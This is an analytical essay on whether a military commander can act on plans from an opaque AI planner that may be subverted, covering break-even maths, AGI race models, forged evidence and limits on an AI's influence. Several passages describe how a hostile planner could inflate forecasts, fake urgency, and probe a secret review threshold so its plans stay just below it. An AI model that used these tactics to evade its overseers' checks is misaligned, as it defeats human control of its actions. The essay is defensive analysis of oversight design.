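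Suppose the garrison is so close to collapse that a five-day delay would destroy four-fifths of the gain from a sound plan, which makes d 0.2. With q still at 0.5, the commander would execute late without new evidence only if p were below 2 percent. Above that, the two-period model's condition for waiting becomes 100p > 9 × (1 − p), so waiting is better than executing immediately once p passes 8.3 percent, compared with 3.8 percent when d was 0.8. If the delay destroyed the entire gain, the threshold would be 9.1 percent, the break-even probability in the basic case. It can't go higher, because above 9.1 percent the understood plan is better than the opaque one even without a delay. Urgency can therefore justify skipping the checks only when the opaque plan, launched today, would be better than the understood one.

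Refusing the opaque plan gives the enemy no extra time, since the army can advance along the coast road tomorrow morning. But the enemy may already have made that road more dangerous. If that lowers the understood plan's value by 10 units, the break-even probability rises from 9.1 to 18.2 percent. If new enemy forces instead make every outcome worse by 20 units, the opaque plan is worth −10 if sound and −120 if subverted, and the understood plan is worth −20. The break-even probability is then (−10 + 20) / (−10 + 120), which is still 9.1 percent.

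The enemy's strength justifies more risk only if it hurts the understood plan more than it hurts the opaque plan when that plan is sound. This could easily happen if the enemy has its own AI planner, which may be very good at predicting what human staff officers will do. Suppose the enemy takes 30 units off the understood plan and only 10 off the opaque plan if it is sound, while a subverted plan still loses 100. The threshold then rises to 30 percent. This is the most convincing version of Hill and Blair's warning about an enemy who accepts advice that its rival rejects.

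It assumes, however, that the enemy's planner is working for the enemy. With the port's stakes, a side that carries out its planner's plans gains an average of 4.5 units per operation if the chance of subversion is 5 percent, but loses 3.2 if the chance is 12 percent. An enemy that rushes ahead with an untested planner may be harming itself, so the commander would need some evidence about that planner before treating the enemy's haste as a reason to hurry too.

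### A race in which the size of the disaster cancels out

So far, the commander's side could avoid the loss from a subverted plan by refusing to carry it out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) analyses a case where refusing does not give this protection. Two states are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform every human cognitive task. If the first system deployed is misaligned, both states suffer the same catastrophe.

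Let V be the value of the prize, π the probability that the system is safe, I the cost of deploying it, S the share of the prize that goes to the side that comes second, and D the cost of the catastrophe to each side. The payoffs are

leader = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

A state tries to go first when the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The catastrophe term, (1 − π) × D, appears in both and cancels. This leaves a racing threshold, the value of the prize above which each state would rather lead than follow:

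racing threshold = I / ((1 − 2S) × π)

D doesn't appear in it. A leader who asks whether deploying has a positive expected value would use a different threshold, which does include D:

positive-value threshold = (I + (1 − π) × D) / ((1 − S) × π)

Take a deployment cost of 10, a safety probability of 0.8, and a second place that is worth nothing, so that S is zero. The racing threshold is 10/0.8, or 12.5, however bad the catastrophe would be. If D is 200, the positive-value threshold is 50/0.8, or 62.5. If D is 400, it is 112.5. The gap between the two thresholds grows from 50 to 100. Tan calls this gap the "suicide region", because states inside it race to deploy systems that they expect to make them worse off. (The paper subtracts the thresholds in the opposite order, which gives the gap the wrong sign, but it is right that the gap widens as D rises.)

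Suppose the prize is worth 40 and D is 200. The leader can expect 32 − 40 − 10 = −18, and the follower can expect −40. Each state would rather lose 18 than 40, so each tries to deploy first, even though both would lose nothing if neither deployed.

Racing also leaves less time to make the system safer. In Tan's model, the probability of safety rises with research time according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time and λ the rate of learning. If research so far has brought π to 0.8, 43 percent more time would bring it to 0.9. The leader's expected payoff would then be 36 − 20 − 10 = 6 instead of −18. The comparison between leading and following leaves out the benefit of waiting because it uses the same date and the same π for both roles.

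States that think they are more careful than their rivals have a further reason to hurry. If a state believes its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, going first seems to reduce the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. With D at 200, that reduction is worth 20 units, twice the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the people who fear the catastrophe most may hurry most. Both sides can believe they are the more careful one, though at least one must be wrong.

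### Whose loss is it?

The cancellation doesn't apply to the relief of the port. If the opaque plan is subverted, the commander's army loses two divisions and a depot and the enemy loses nothing, so the catastrophe term appears only in the payoff of the side that acts. With S at zero, that side should act only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π) × D) / π. This gives 62.5 and 112.5 in Tan's example, the same as the positive-value thresholds. A larger possible loss is again a reason for more caution.

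Tan makes the same point about nuclear deterrence. If a state can survive by waiting, because neither side will strike while the other can retaliate, the losses from war still count in the comparison and restrain both sides. Tan's proposal to penalize whoever deploys an unsafe system works similarly, because it adds a loss to the leader's payoff that the follower doesn't share.

Many military failures are private in this sense. In 2003, Patriot air defence batteries operating in a largely automatic mode shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. According to Kane and Chaudhry, operating this way had conditioned the crews to trust the system, and the crews had no means of questioning it when its assumptions failed. The coalition bore the whole loss. When losses are private, the side that waits may even benefit, since it can watch the other side's planner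 fail.

Rival firms don't always rush when each bears its own losses from failure. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds 2002) studies two firms that can make an irreversible investment in competing research projects, where the winner takes the whole patent. In one outcome, the fear of coming second outweighs the value of waiting, and one firm invests well before its rival. In the other, both firms wait longer than they would if they cooperated, because each is afraid of starting a patent race. Tan reports that Weeds compares these waiting firms to marathon runners who pace one another and put off the sprint.

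Other military catastrophes would harm both sides. An operation that set off a nuclear war would devastate them, and the release of an engineered pathogen might too. Tan's list of possible applications includes weapons in space. A planner could also have a hidden objective that threatens everyone, such as gaining control of networks and weapons far beyond those of the army it serves. The same planner could cause either kind of loss, depending on its aim and on what the army gives it to use.

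The break-even formula can allow for losses that are partly shared. Let k be the fraction of the expected loss from subversion that the army would suffer anyway if it held back, because the enemy would carry out a similar plan with the same chance of subversion. Executing is then better when (1 − p) × G > (1 − k) × p × L, so

break-even probability = G / (G + (1 − k) × L)

With G at 10 and L at 100, this gives a threshold of 9.1 percent when k is zero, 16.7 percent when it is a half and 50 percent when it is nine-tenths. At a k of 1 the threshold is 100 percent, which is Tan's result in the commander's terms. For k to be high, the enemy must be likely to act and a failure of its plan must do much the same damage to the commander's side. If the enemy has an even chance of acting and half of the damage would spill over, k is a quarter and the threshold is 11.8 percent.

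The prospect of an enemy using its own AI planner justifies carrying out a dangerous plan only if doing so would also prevent the enemy from using that planner. Tan's race ends when one state deploys, but a war doesn't end when one side carries out an AI plan. If the enemy will use its planner whatever the commander does, the commander faces the risk from that planner either way. Carrying out the commander's own plan adds a second risk, and the threshold returns to 9.1 percent.

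### When both sides could hold back

Even if both sides would suffer the catastrophe, Tan's result depends on what each expects the other to do. The follower's payoff is what a state gets when its rival deploys, so comparing leading with following assumes that one of them will deploy. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) analyses the earlier stage, when two states can still choose whether to race. According to Tan's summary, it finds that mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first.

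The two results are compatible, as Tan's payoffs show. The table below gives one side's expected payoff when D is 200, assuming each side has an even chance of being first if both race.

| | Prize worth 40 | Prize worth 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only this side acts | −18 | 14 |
| Only the rival acts | −40 | −40 |
| Both race | −29 | −13 |

With a prize of 80, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both end up worse off than if they had both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a prize of 40, each side does better by racing if the other races, and by holding back if the other holds back. The prize of 40 is inside the suicide region, so in this example, if both states can still choose, the better choice for each depends on whether it believes the other will hold back.

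Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this second situation a trust dilemma, and argue that it describes the competition to build superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does. The race is often motivated by the assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that if this is true, the race is also extremely dangerous, because it raises the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

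The table also shows how much trust each side needs. With a prize of 40, holding back is better if the rival is more than 38 percent likely to hold back too. If D is 400 instead of 200, the threshold falls to 16 percent. A worse catastrophe therefore restrains states when each thinks the other might hold back, but it has no effect once each is certain that the other will go ahead. Tan predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", won't slow the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs. That is plausible late in a race, but earlier, a disaster that convinced both sides that D was larger could make restraint easier.

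Each side has to trust the other. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but the householder may shoot because the burglar might, and the burglar may shoot because the householder seems about to.

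The same thing can happen with the figures in the table. Suppose one government does not want to race and at first thinks its rival feels the same. It then learns that the rival puts the chance of restraint at only 30 percent. The rival needs 38 percent to hold back, so it will race, and the first government now has to race as well, though neither has changed its aims. A false report about what one side believes could have the same effect, so an enemy or a planner could spread doubt on purpose.

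Speed makes this fear worse. If a headquarters can turn an AI plan into an attack within an hour, its rival has less time to find out whether unusual troop movements are an exercise. Tan's variable S measures what remains for the side that moves second. Raising S from zero to a quarter doubles the racing threshold from 12.5 to 25, and at one half neither side has any reason to go first. In war, dispersed forces and protected reserves could have a similar effect, because an army that can survive a first strike has less need to strike first.

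### Can each side see the other stop?

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine what rivals need to stop together. They model two firms that keep advancing a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. Advancing raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's. It also risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and this risk depends on the more advanced firm. They note that the model may also apply to states.

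A firm that thinks only about its next step should continue as long as the proportional rise in its profits is larger than the risk of disaster. At some point the rise is no longer larger than the risk, even for a firm whose rival has already stopped. If each firm can immediately see what the other does, and both know that both are rational, neither will go past that point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue.

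This reasoning can fail if a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind and remains exposed to the disaster until its rival notices. If the delay is long enough, both may keep racing until the disaster happens, even though each would prefer that both stop.

Doubts about the rival do more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be a "crazy type" that never stops, and give an example in which the disaster would arrive after one period of racing on average. For each unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing until the disaster is worth 1.18, and stopping alone against a rival that never stops is worth 0.74. If news of a stop takes two periods on average to arrive, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational:

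| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Both firms always race until disaster |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms may stop at once or race until disaster |
| Above 17.4% | Two rational firms are increasingly unlikely to race for ever |

At 50 percent, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most 4.4 percent. These thresholds are low because the danger in the example is so great. If the risk of disaster per period were 0.6 instead of 1, a firm would have to be about 38 percent sure of its rival before it would gain by stopping first. Two armies that think AI planners are only slightly dangerous would therefore have to trust each other much more before giving them up.

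More transparency doesn't always help. Two firms that each put the chance of a rational rival at about 8 percent can still agree to stop together if news takes more than 2.3 periods to arrive. If news arrives sooner, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and the agreement fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news takes less than about 0.6 of a period. Tan expects a similar problem with inspections. They calm a race while both sides are far from finishing, but a side that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system.

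Armies would struggle to meet these conditions. A division following an AI planner's orders looks much like one following a general's, so neither side could easily see that the other had stopped acting on opaque plans. Either side could also easily reverse its decision to stop, since a headquarters could go back to using its planner within hours. Fudenberg and Koh point out that their limit on the race depends on stopping being permanent. If it isn't, threats to resume can prolong the race, although they can also help both sides stop earlier.

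Their model also assumes that the danger ends when both firms stop. But part of the danger will remain if a planner with a hidden objective already has access to an army's networks. When danger persists in this way, Fudenberg and Koh find that only the risk added by further racing restrains a firm. A high risk that has stopped rising doesn't slow the race, and a higher background risk can prolong it because the firms have less of a future to protect. An agreement to stop is therefore likely to work better if governments make it before such planners are part of their forces.

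The commander of the relief force can't arrange any of this before six in the morning and has to take the enemy's behaviour as given. Since the loss at the port would be private, the enemy's haste affects the decision there only through d and the value of the coast road. A government deciding whether to let AI planners direct nuclear forces has more time, and more reason to talk to its rival first.

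## Can the enemy or the planner distort the calculation?

The enemy may be able to influence what the commander outside the port believes. Every input to the calculation comes from a report, a forecast or somebody's judgment, and people or machines with an interest in the result can interfere with all three. An enemy who fears a sound plan wants the chance of subversion to look high, while a planner with a hidden objective benefits if that chance looks low, the gain looks large and the deadline looks close.

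### A leaked log

Suppose an intelligence officer produces a leaked log in which the planner seems to discuss how to hide its real purpose from the staff. The staff believe such a log would turn up 50 percent of the time if the planner were hostile and 1 percent of the time if it were honest, perhaps because someone had mislabelled a training exercise, so the likelihood ratio is 50. If h, the credence in a hidden objective, was 5 percent before, the odds were 5 to 95. Multiplying by 50 makes them 250 to 95, which raises h to 72 percent.

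But the enemy may be able to forge a log like this. Suppose it would succeed one time in five, whichever kind of planner the army has. The chance of seeing such a log is then

hostile planner: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

honest planner: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208

Forgery barely changes how often a damning log appears when the planner is hostile, but it makes such a log about twenty times more common when the planner is honest. The likelihood ratio therefore falls to about 2.9, and h rises only to 13 percent.

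Even a commander who allows for forgery may refuse a sound plan. If a hostile planner has an 80 percent chance of using the port operation for its own ends, the log raises p from 4 percent to 10.5 percent, above the break-even probability of 9.1 percent. Forgery raises the chance that an honest planner loses the commander's approval from 1 percent to 21 percent.

| Chance that the enemy plants a log | Likelihood ratio | h after the log | p at the port |
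|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 72% | 58% |
| 1% | 25 | 57% | 46% |
| 5% | 8.8 | 32% | 25% |
| 20% | 2.9 | 13% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 7% | 5.8% |

Once the chance of forgery passes about 25 percent, the commander should carry out the plan even after seeing the log. An enemy who forges too often can therefore no longer stop sound plans with forged logs. But the commander would then also disregard a genuine log, which is what a hostile planner would want.

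If no log appears, h falls from 5 to 2.6 percent, however often the enemy forges logs. Forgery reduces the chance that no log appears by the same proportion for both kinds of planner, so it doesn't change the likelihood ratio.

### The CIA's search for moles

Suspicion seriously harmed the CIA in the 1960s, when it searched its own staff for Soviet agents. James Angleton, who ran its counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, had good reasons to be suspicious. As a young officer during the Second World War, he knew of Britain's Double Cross operation, which turned German spies and used them to send false reports to Germany. His friend Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer, proved to be a Soviet agent. By the early 1960s the Soviets had also exposed many Western agents and operations, according to *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors* (Robarge, 2009). Robarge, the CIA's chief historian,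 thinks Angleton was justified in presuming that the Soviets had penetrated the CIA too.

The search depended heavily on Anatoliy Golitsyn, a defector from the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, who described a mole code-named Sasha and a vast Soviet programme of deception. Robarge notes that Angleton had no other source, human or technical, to guide the search. According to *A Fixation on Moles* (Royden, 2011), Angleton became convinced that the KGB had agents high in the CIA and was using their information to send the agency false recruits. When another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected in 1964, Angleton and several colleagues concluded that the KGB had sent him to discredit Golitsyn.

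John Hart, a retired CIA officer, later reviewed the case in an internal CIA study that became known as "The Monster Plot". Intelligence officers normally test a source by checking whether independent sources confirm what he says. Hart found that the theory of a Soviet master plan had "shattered the whole basis for confirmation", because any other Soviet source might be part of the same plan. Nosenko had suggested that the CIA try to recruit two old friends of his, a senior United Nations official in New York and a diplomat in Paris. The CIA already had independent evidence that both men might be open to an approach. In a July 1964 memorandum, the CIA's Soviet division treated the evidence about the man in New York as support for the suspicion that the KGB was offering him as bait.

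Confirming a defector's story can be a reason to suspect him if the KGB makes sure that its false defectors' stories check out, but then failing to confirm it has to be a reason to suspect him less. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a source is false, and expects to confirm 90 percent of a false source's leads and 60 percent of a genuine one's. A confirmed lead raises the chance that the source is false to 27 percent, and an unconfirmed one lowers it to 6 percent. An officer who grows more suspicious either way isn't learning from the evidence. A staff that treats an AI planner's failures as sabotage and its successes as attempts to win trust makes the same mistake. The planner's successes may be worthless as evidence of loyalty, but that alone doesn't make them evidence of hostility.

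People who use this kind of reasoning can also become its targets. Clare Petty, who had worked on Angleton's staff, came to believe that Angleton was either a fraud or a KGB agent himself.

Historians still disagree about how much damage the search did. Hart's study cites a 1968 report by the CIA's inspector general, which criticised the Soviet division for excessive pessimism and for assuming that Soviet intelligence almost never missed an opportunity. But Hart had no time to examine the effect on operations in depth, and the study states that "nobody knows" how many more agents the CIA might have gained.

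The historian John Prados said at a 2012 conference (proceedings edited by Hoffman and Ostermann, 2014, as *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions*) that the CIA had developed no significant Soviet sources between 1960 and 1975, and at least ten in the following decade. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the case of Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the Americans and the British in the early 1960s, though Hart notes that Penkovsky had great trouble getting them to accept him. Tennent Bagley, who handled Nosenko and came to believe the KGB had sent him, told the same conference, "There never was any paralysis whatsoever." Robarge took a middle view, saying that internal records show the Soviet division was "alive and kicking", although there were warnings that its activity was declining.

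They also disagree about Nosenko. The Washington Times (2007) refers readers of Bagley's book to a 1987 article in which Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who had read the whole file, explained why the agency finally accepted Nosenko as genuine. Robarge considers Hart's and Bagley's accounts incompatible versions of the same events, and doubts that anyone can settle the matter without the original case files. Overall, he judges that Angleton's suspicion was useful until the early 1960s and harmful for roughly the next ten years.

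Bagley also blames the reaction against Angleton. He says the CIA became so afraid of seeming paranoid that it gave sources the benefit of the doubt, and later learned that all of its agents in Cuba had been under Cuban control. Bagley had his own reputation to defend, but false alarms often have this effect. An army that has wrongly accused its planner once may dismiss the next warning even if it is real.

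### When delay is enough for the enemy

The enemy at the port could do harm just by delaying the plan, which takes much less doubt than making the commander refuse it. Losing five days would reduce the gain from a sound plan by a fifth. Suppose h is 4 percent and p is 3.2 percent. In the two-period model, waiting is better than executing once p passes 3.8 percent, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 is enough to raise it that far. If there were no later sailing, the ratio would have to be 3.1 to make the commander refuse. A rumour might be enough to cause the delay, but a refusal would take something more like the leaked log.

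Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, describe a workshop they held for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, about an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They offered the participants a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences. The participants immediately wanted to know more about the system and why it recommended what it did. Before trusting its advice, they also wanted to weigh it against that of the human experts in the room.

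The participants in this exercise were technology and regional experts, and the assistant was imaginary, so Hill and Blair overstate it when they cite it as a simulation in which leaders hesitated to act on AI advice. It is better evidence of what well-informed people would ask than of how leaders would treat a real system under attack. The participants' questions were also sensible.

The enemy could add to the delay with material unrelated to the planner. In the same scenario, Chivvis and Kavanagh considered a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials would need time to determine whether it was real, and an angry public might demand action before they finished. Even proof that the video was fake might come too late to calm the public.

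Chivvis and Kavanagh also warn of the opposite danger, that officials short of time might simply go along with the AI. One expert at the workshop compared having an AI at the table to having Henry Kissinger there. Chivvis and Kavanagh think the outcome could depend on how much experience officials already have with the system. A commander who has asked the obvious questions in peacetime will need less time for them in a crisis, and an enemy will find it harder to cause delay by prompting those questions.

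### Why a fixed threshold is easy to exploit

An enemy who knows that the commander refuses any plan with p above 9.1 percent knows how much doubt to create to get a plan refused. A planner that knows the limit can shape its proposals to stay just below it. Similarly, if headquarters sends every plan with an estimated loss above 50 units to outside specialists, a hostile planner will write plans that appear to risk 45, and may spread the damage over several of them.

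Headquarters could keep the limit secret, but the planner can learn a lot from which of its plans go to the specialists. If the limit is between 0 and 100 and the planner can choose the apparent loss of each proposal, it can find the limit to within one unit in seven proposals. The planner may also have access to the staff's files.

Random checks don't have this weakness, because the planner can know the odds without knowing which plans the staff will check. Suppose the specialists also review one in five of the plans below the limit and catch half of the subverted ones they see. Each subverted plan then has a 10 percent chance of exposure. If continued trust is worth 40 units to the planner, it risks losing 4 units on average, so it has a reason to betray only when it would gain more than that. Reviewing every plan would raise the average loss to 20 units. Random checks can therefore deter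 small betrayals with few reviews, but not one that would gain the planner 60 units at the port.

The commander could also randomise the decision. If a leaked log led to refusal only half the time, forging one would be worth half as much to the enemy. When the chance of forgery is 20 percent, p after the log is 10.5 percent and executing the plan loses only 1.6 units on average, so executing it half the time loses 0.8. That loss might be worth accepting if it persuaded the enemy to stop forging. When the log is almost certainly genuine, executing the plan loses 54 units on average, so the commander should always refuse.

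Deciding in advance which evidence counts is a better defence against forgery and the kind of reasoning that trapped the CIA. Hart's study found that in the 1960s the agency had no explicit written criteria for judging whether a Soviet defector was genuine, and no written procedures for evaluating what he said. Angleton preferred to make his case orally and never produced a complete written report on the threat he described. Others could examine his staff's information dispassionately only after he left, and they consistently found no support for his central claims.

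Before an operation, the commander's staff could write down what evidence would raise or lower h, and roughly by how much. They might accept a log only if it matched a copy on a machine that neither the planner nor the enemy could reach. If this cut the chance of a successful forgery from 20 percent to 1 percent, the likelihood ratio of a log would rise from 2.9 to 25. An enemy who stole the criteria would know what to forge, so the staff should choose evidence that is hard to forge even for someone who knows what they are looking for. They also need a way to consider kinds of warning they hadn't foreseen, and preferably someone other than the person who found the warning would decide how much weight to give it.

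The staff should hide the criteria from the planner and the enemy, but not from everyone else. Angleton's secrecy protected his theory from colleagues who might have corrected it.

### Estimates from the planner itself

A hostile planner has less need to forge anything if the staff already use its figures. Suppose it raises the forecast gain from 10 to 12, lowers the possible loss from 100 to 80, and changes the forecast for the understood plan from breaking even to a probable loss of 5 units. None of these changes would look strange in a staff paper, but together they raise the break-even probability from 9.1 to 18.5 percent.

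A hostile planner also has a reason to exaggerate the urgency, because a short deadline leaves the staff no time to find out whether the plan is subverted. In the two-period model, a commander who puts p at 5 percent should wait if four-fifths of the gain would remain after five days. If the planner claims that only three-fifths would remain, acting at once seems better by 1.3 units. A subverted plan would then go ahead without further checks, whereas waiting would have given the staff an even chance of catching the subversion.

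A loyal planner will also report urgency when it is real, so the commander can't treat every deadline as a trick. If loyal planners call 30 percent of operations urgent and hostile ones 90 percent, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises h from 5 to 14 percent. That calculation no longer applies once the staff have confirmed the deadline themselves. If the garrison's own officers have counted three days' food, for example, both kinds of planner would probably report that the operation is urgent.

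The deadline should therefore come from the garrison and the naval officers who know the sailing times. The staff should work out the loss from what the plan leaves exposed, and the commanders who would carry out the understood plan should estimate its value. Political leaders can say how much relieving the port is worth. Only the forecast of what the opaque plan would achieve may have to come from the planner, because nobody else understands how that plan is supposed to work.

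Figures from other sources can also be biased. Chivvis and Kavanagh note that an AI system tends to reflect its builders' assumptions, so one built by the Department of Defense might recommend different actions from one built by another agency. The office that owns the planner has an interest in the planner's success, so it shouldn't be the only one to estimate the loss.

### Why the best-looking plan usually disappoints

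Even a loyal planner whose estimates are too low as often as too high will tend to recommend plans that do worse than it forecast. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains that when a planner compares many plans and recommends the one with the highest estimate, a plan is more likely to be chosen if its estimate happens to be too high.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that, when estimates are unbiased, the chosen plan's estimated value is on average at least as high as its true value. The planner chooses the plan with the highest estimate, so that plan's estimate is at least as high as the truly best plan's, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best plan. That difference averages zero for the best plan, so it averages zero or more for the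 chosen one.

The overestimate grows with the number of plans compared. If three plans are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate exceeds the truth by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The figure is 1.54 for ten plans and about 2 for thirty, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. An AI planner might compare a thousand, which would raise the overestimate to about 3.2. Searching more widely is one of the planner's main advantages over human staff, but it also makes the chosen plan's forecast less trustworthy.

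The effect is weaker when one plan is much better than the others. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original paper gives figures for three plans whose true values are evenly spaced. With a spacing of one standard deviation of the errors, the planner picks the best plan 73 percent of the time and the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations (the original paper gave 0.22). With a spacing of two standard deviations, the overestimate falls to 0.21. Errors that all the estimates share also contribute less to the effect, because they don't change which plan is chosen. But if the planner's model of the enemy is too optimistic about every plan, that error remains in the forecast.

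Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with what one would have expected beforehand. In the simplest case,

corrected value = average + w × (estimate − average)

w = spread² / (spread² + error²)

The average and the spread are the mean and standard deviation of the true values of plans of this kind, and the error is the standard deviation of the estimates' errors. Suppose plans for operations like the relief of the port are worth 4 units on average, and the spread and the error are both 3. Then w is 0.5, and a forecast of 10 becomes 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. The break-even probability of subversion falls from 9.1 to 6.5 percent.

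Opaque plans need a larger correction because nobody can check the steps of the forecast, so its error is likely to be larger. With an error of 6 instead of 3, w is 0.2 and the forecast of 10 shrinks to 5.2. The correction can also change which plan looks best. A plan with a forecast of 8 and an error of 1 has a corrected value of 7.6, which is higher than the 7 in the first example.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician who reached similar results independently, stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that choosing the plan with the highest estimate isn't necessarily a bad decision. If all the estimates are equally reliable, that plan is still the best choice, and only its value is overstated. But that value is the commander's G, which helps determine whether to use any of the planner's plans.

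Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for the correction would come from. The staff could compare the planner's forecasts for its thirty earlier plans with what those plans achieved. The planner chose those plans the same way, so the comparison already includes the optimizer's curse. If the staff has lowered the forecast to match that record, it shouldn't correct for the curse again. The record may still understate the curse's effect if the planner compared many more plans for the port than for smaller operations.

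The same effect can make p look too low. Suppose an army has three AI planners, each with a true p of 8 percent, and its auditors estimate p with a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the commander picks the planner that looks safest, its estimated p will average 5.5 percent. That is just below the 5.7 percent threshold that allows for honest mistakes, although none of the three planners is safe enough to use.

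These corrections assume the errors are accidental. If a hostile planner knew the staff would move its forecast halfway towards an average of 4, it could report 16 instead of 10, and the correction would bring the figure back to 10.

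## Can the plan be carried out with less at risk?

Carrying out half the plan, for example by sending one division instead of two and firing half of the air force's missiles, gains nothing on average if it halves the benefit as well as the loss. A commander who trusts neither the planner nor the staff's figures may be tempted to compromise in this way.

Let *f* be the fraction of the plan that the army carries out, and suppose that gain and loss are both proportional to it. The expected value is

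(1 − p) × f × G − p × f × L = f × [(1 − p) × G − p × L]

The expression in square brackets is the value of the whole plan, and f only scales it. With G at 10 and L at 100, the whole plan is worth 4.5 units when p is 5 percent, and half of it is worth 2.25. When p is 12 percent, the whole plan loses 3.2 units and half of it loses 1.6. The break-even probability is 9.1 percent whatever f is. A commander who wants the best average result should therefore carry out all of the plan or none of it.

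This changes if the gain and loss grow at different rates. The army's reserves might cover for one missing division but not for two, so a subverted plan might do little harm until it reached a certain size. If the loss grows with the square of f while the gain stays proportional, the best choice at a p of 8 percent is to carry out 58 percent of the plan, which is worth 2.6 units, compared with 1.2 for the whole plan. But the gain may instead depend on carrying out most of the plan, since a half-destroyed rail junction can still carry trains. If the gain grows with the square of f and the loss is proportional, carrying out half of the plan loses 1.7 units at the same p. The staff would have to understand how the plan works to know which case applies.

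A smaller operation can also give a hostile planner less reason to betray the army. In the earlier example, betrayal at the port was worth 60 units to the planner, and the risk of losing the staff's trust counted 20 units against it. If the planner's reward shrinks in proportion to the plan, betrayal in an operation three-tenths the size is worth only 18 units, less than the 20 against it, so the planner would write an honest plan. The army would then gain 3 units, which is better than executing the full plan if p for the full plan is above 6.4 percent. This works only if the planner learns of the limit before it writes the plan, because cutting down a plan that is already subverted doesn't make it honest.

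Risk aversion is another reason to carry out only part of the plan. Suppose an army is worth 150 units in total, and its commander would mind losing half of it as much as he would welcome doubling it. If p is 5 percent, he should carry out about two-thirds of the plan. If the army were worth more than about 220 units, he should carry out all of it.

### Limiting what the planner can influence

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study how much influence to give an AI that may be fully aligned or fully misaligned. In their example, a designer decides which patients receive a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it counts as 1, treating one who doesn't counts as −1, and leaving a patient untreated counts as 0. The designer knows what share of patients need the treatment but not which ones.

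The AI receives an extra attribute of the patients, such as the timing of their irregular heartbeats, and reports how that attribute relates to their need for treatment. The designer then treats every group in which, according to the AI, at least half of the patients need treatment. A misaligned AI can lie about this relationship, but its report has to agree with the overall share of patients who need treatment, which the designer already knows.

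Suppose that share is 25 percent. At the *distrust point*, the designer gives the AI no attribute and treats nobody, so the payoff is zero whether or not the AI is aligned. At the *trust point*, the attribute could separate the patients perfectly. An aligned AI would lead the designer to treat exactly the quarter who need it, for an average payoff of 0.25 per patient, while a misaligned one would lead the designer to treat a quarter who don't, for −0.25.

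The designer can also choose an attribute that separates only 1 percent of patients from the other 99. The best case is then 0.01 and the worst −0.01. A misaligned AI can't get the 99 percent treated, because it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment. That would be nearly half of all patients, and the designer knows that only a quarter need it.

If the share in need is below one-third or above two-thirds in every group the designer can already tell apart, each unit added to the best case takes one unit from the worst. The best available trade-offs, which Fudenberg and Liang call the frontier, then form a straight line between distrust and trust. A designer who maximises expected value should choose one end of that line, trusting the AI if the chance of misalignment is below one half and shutting it out if it is higher. This matches the all-or-nothing result for the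 port when G equals L.

The frontier bends when the share in need is closer to one half. Suppose 40 percent of patients need the treatment and the attribute splits all patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent. If everyone in need is in the smaller group, a misaligned AI can report that nobody there needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. This report matches the known 40 percent, so the designer treats the larger group, and 60 percent of all patients receive a treatment they don't need. The trust point then has a best case of 0.4 and a worst case of −0.6.

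The designer can prevent this lie by making the smaller group just under 20 percent of patients. The AI then can't claim that half of the remaining patients need treatment, because that would be more than 40 percent of the total. This gives the *hedge point*, with a best case of 0.2 and a worst case of −0.2. Moving from there to full trust raises the best case by 0.2 but lowers the worst case by 0.4. The designer should therefore trust the AI if the chance of misalignment is below one-third, hedge if it is between one-third and one half, and shut the AI out if it is above one half.

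Some military decisions resemble this one. If an army sends out a thousand convoys a month and knows that about a quarter of them need an escort, it could let the planner decide whether to escort just ten of the convoys. The planner could then misdirect at most ten escorts, whatever it reported.

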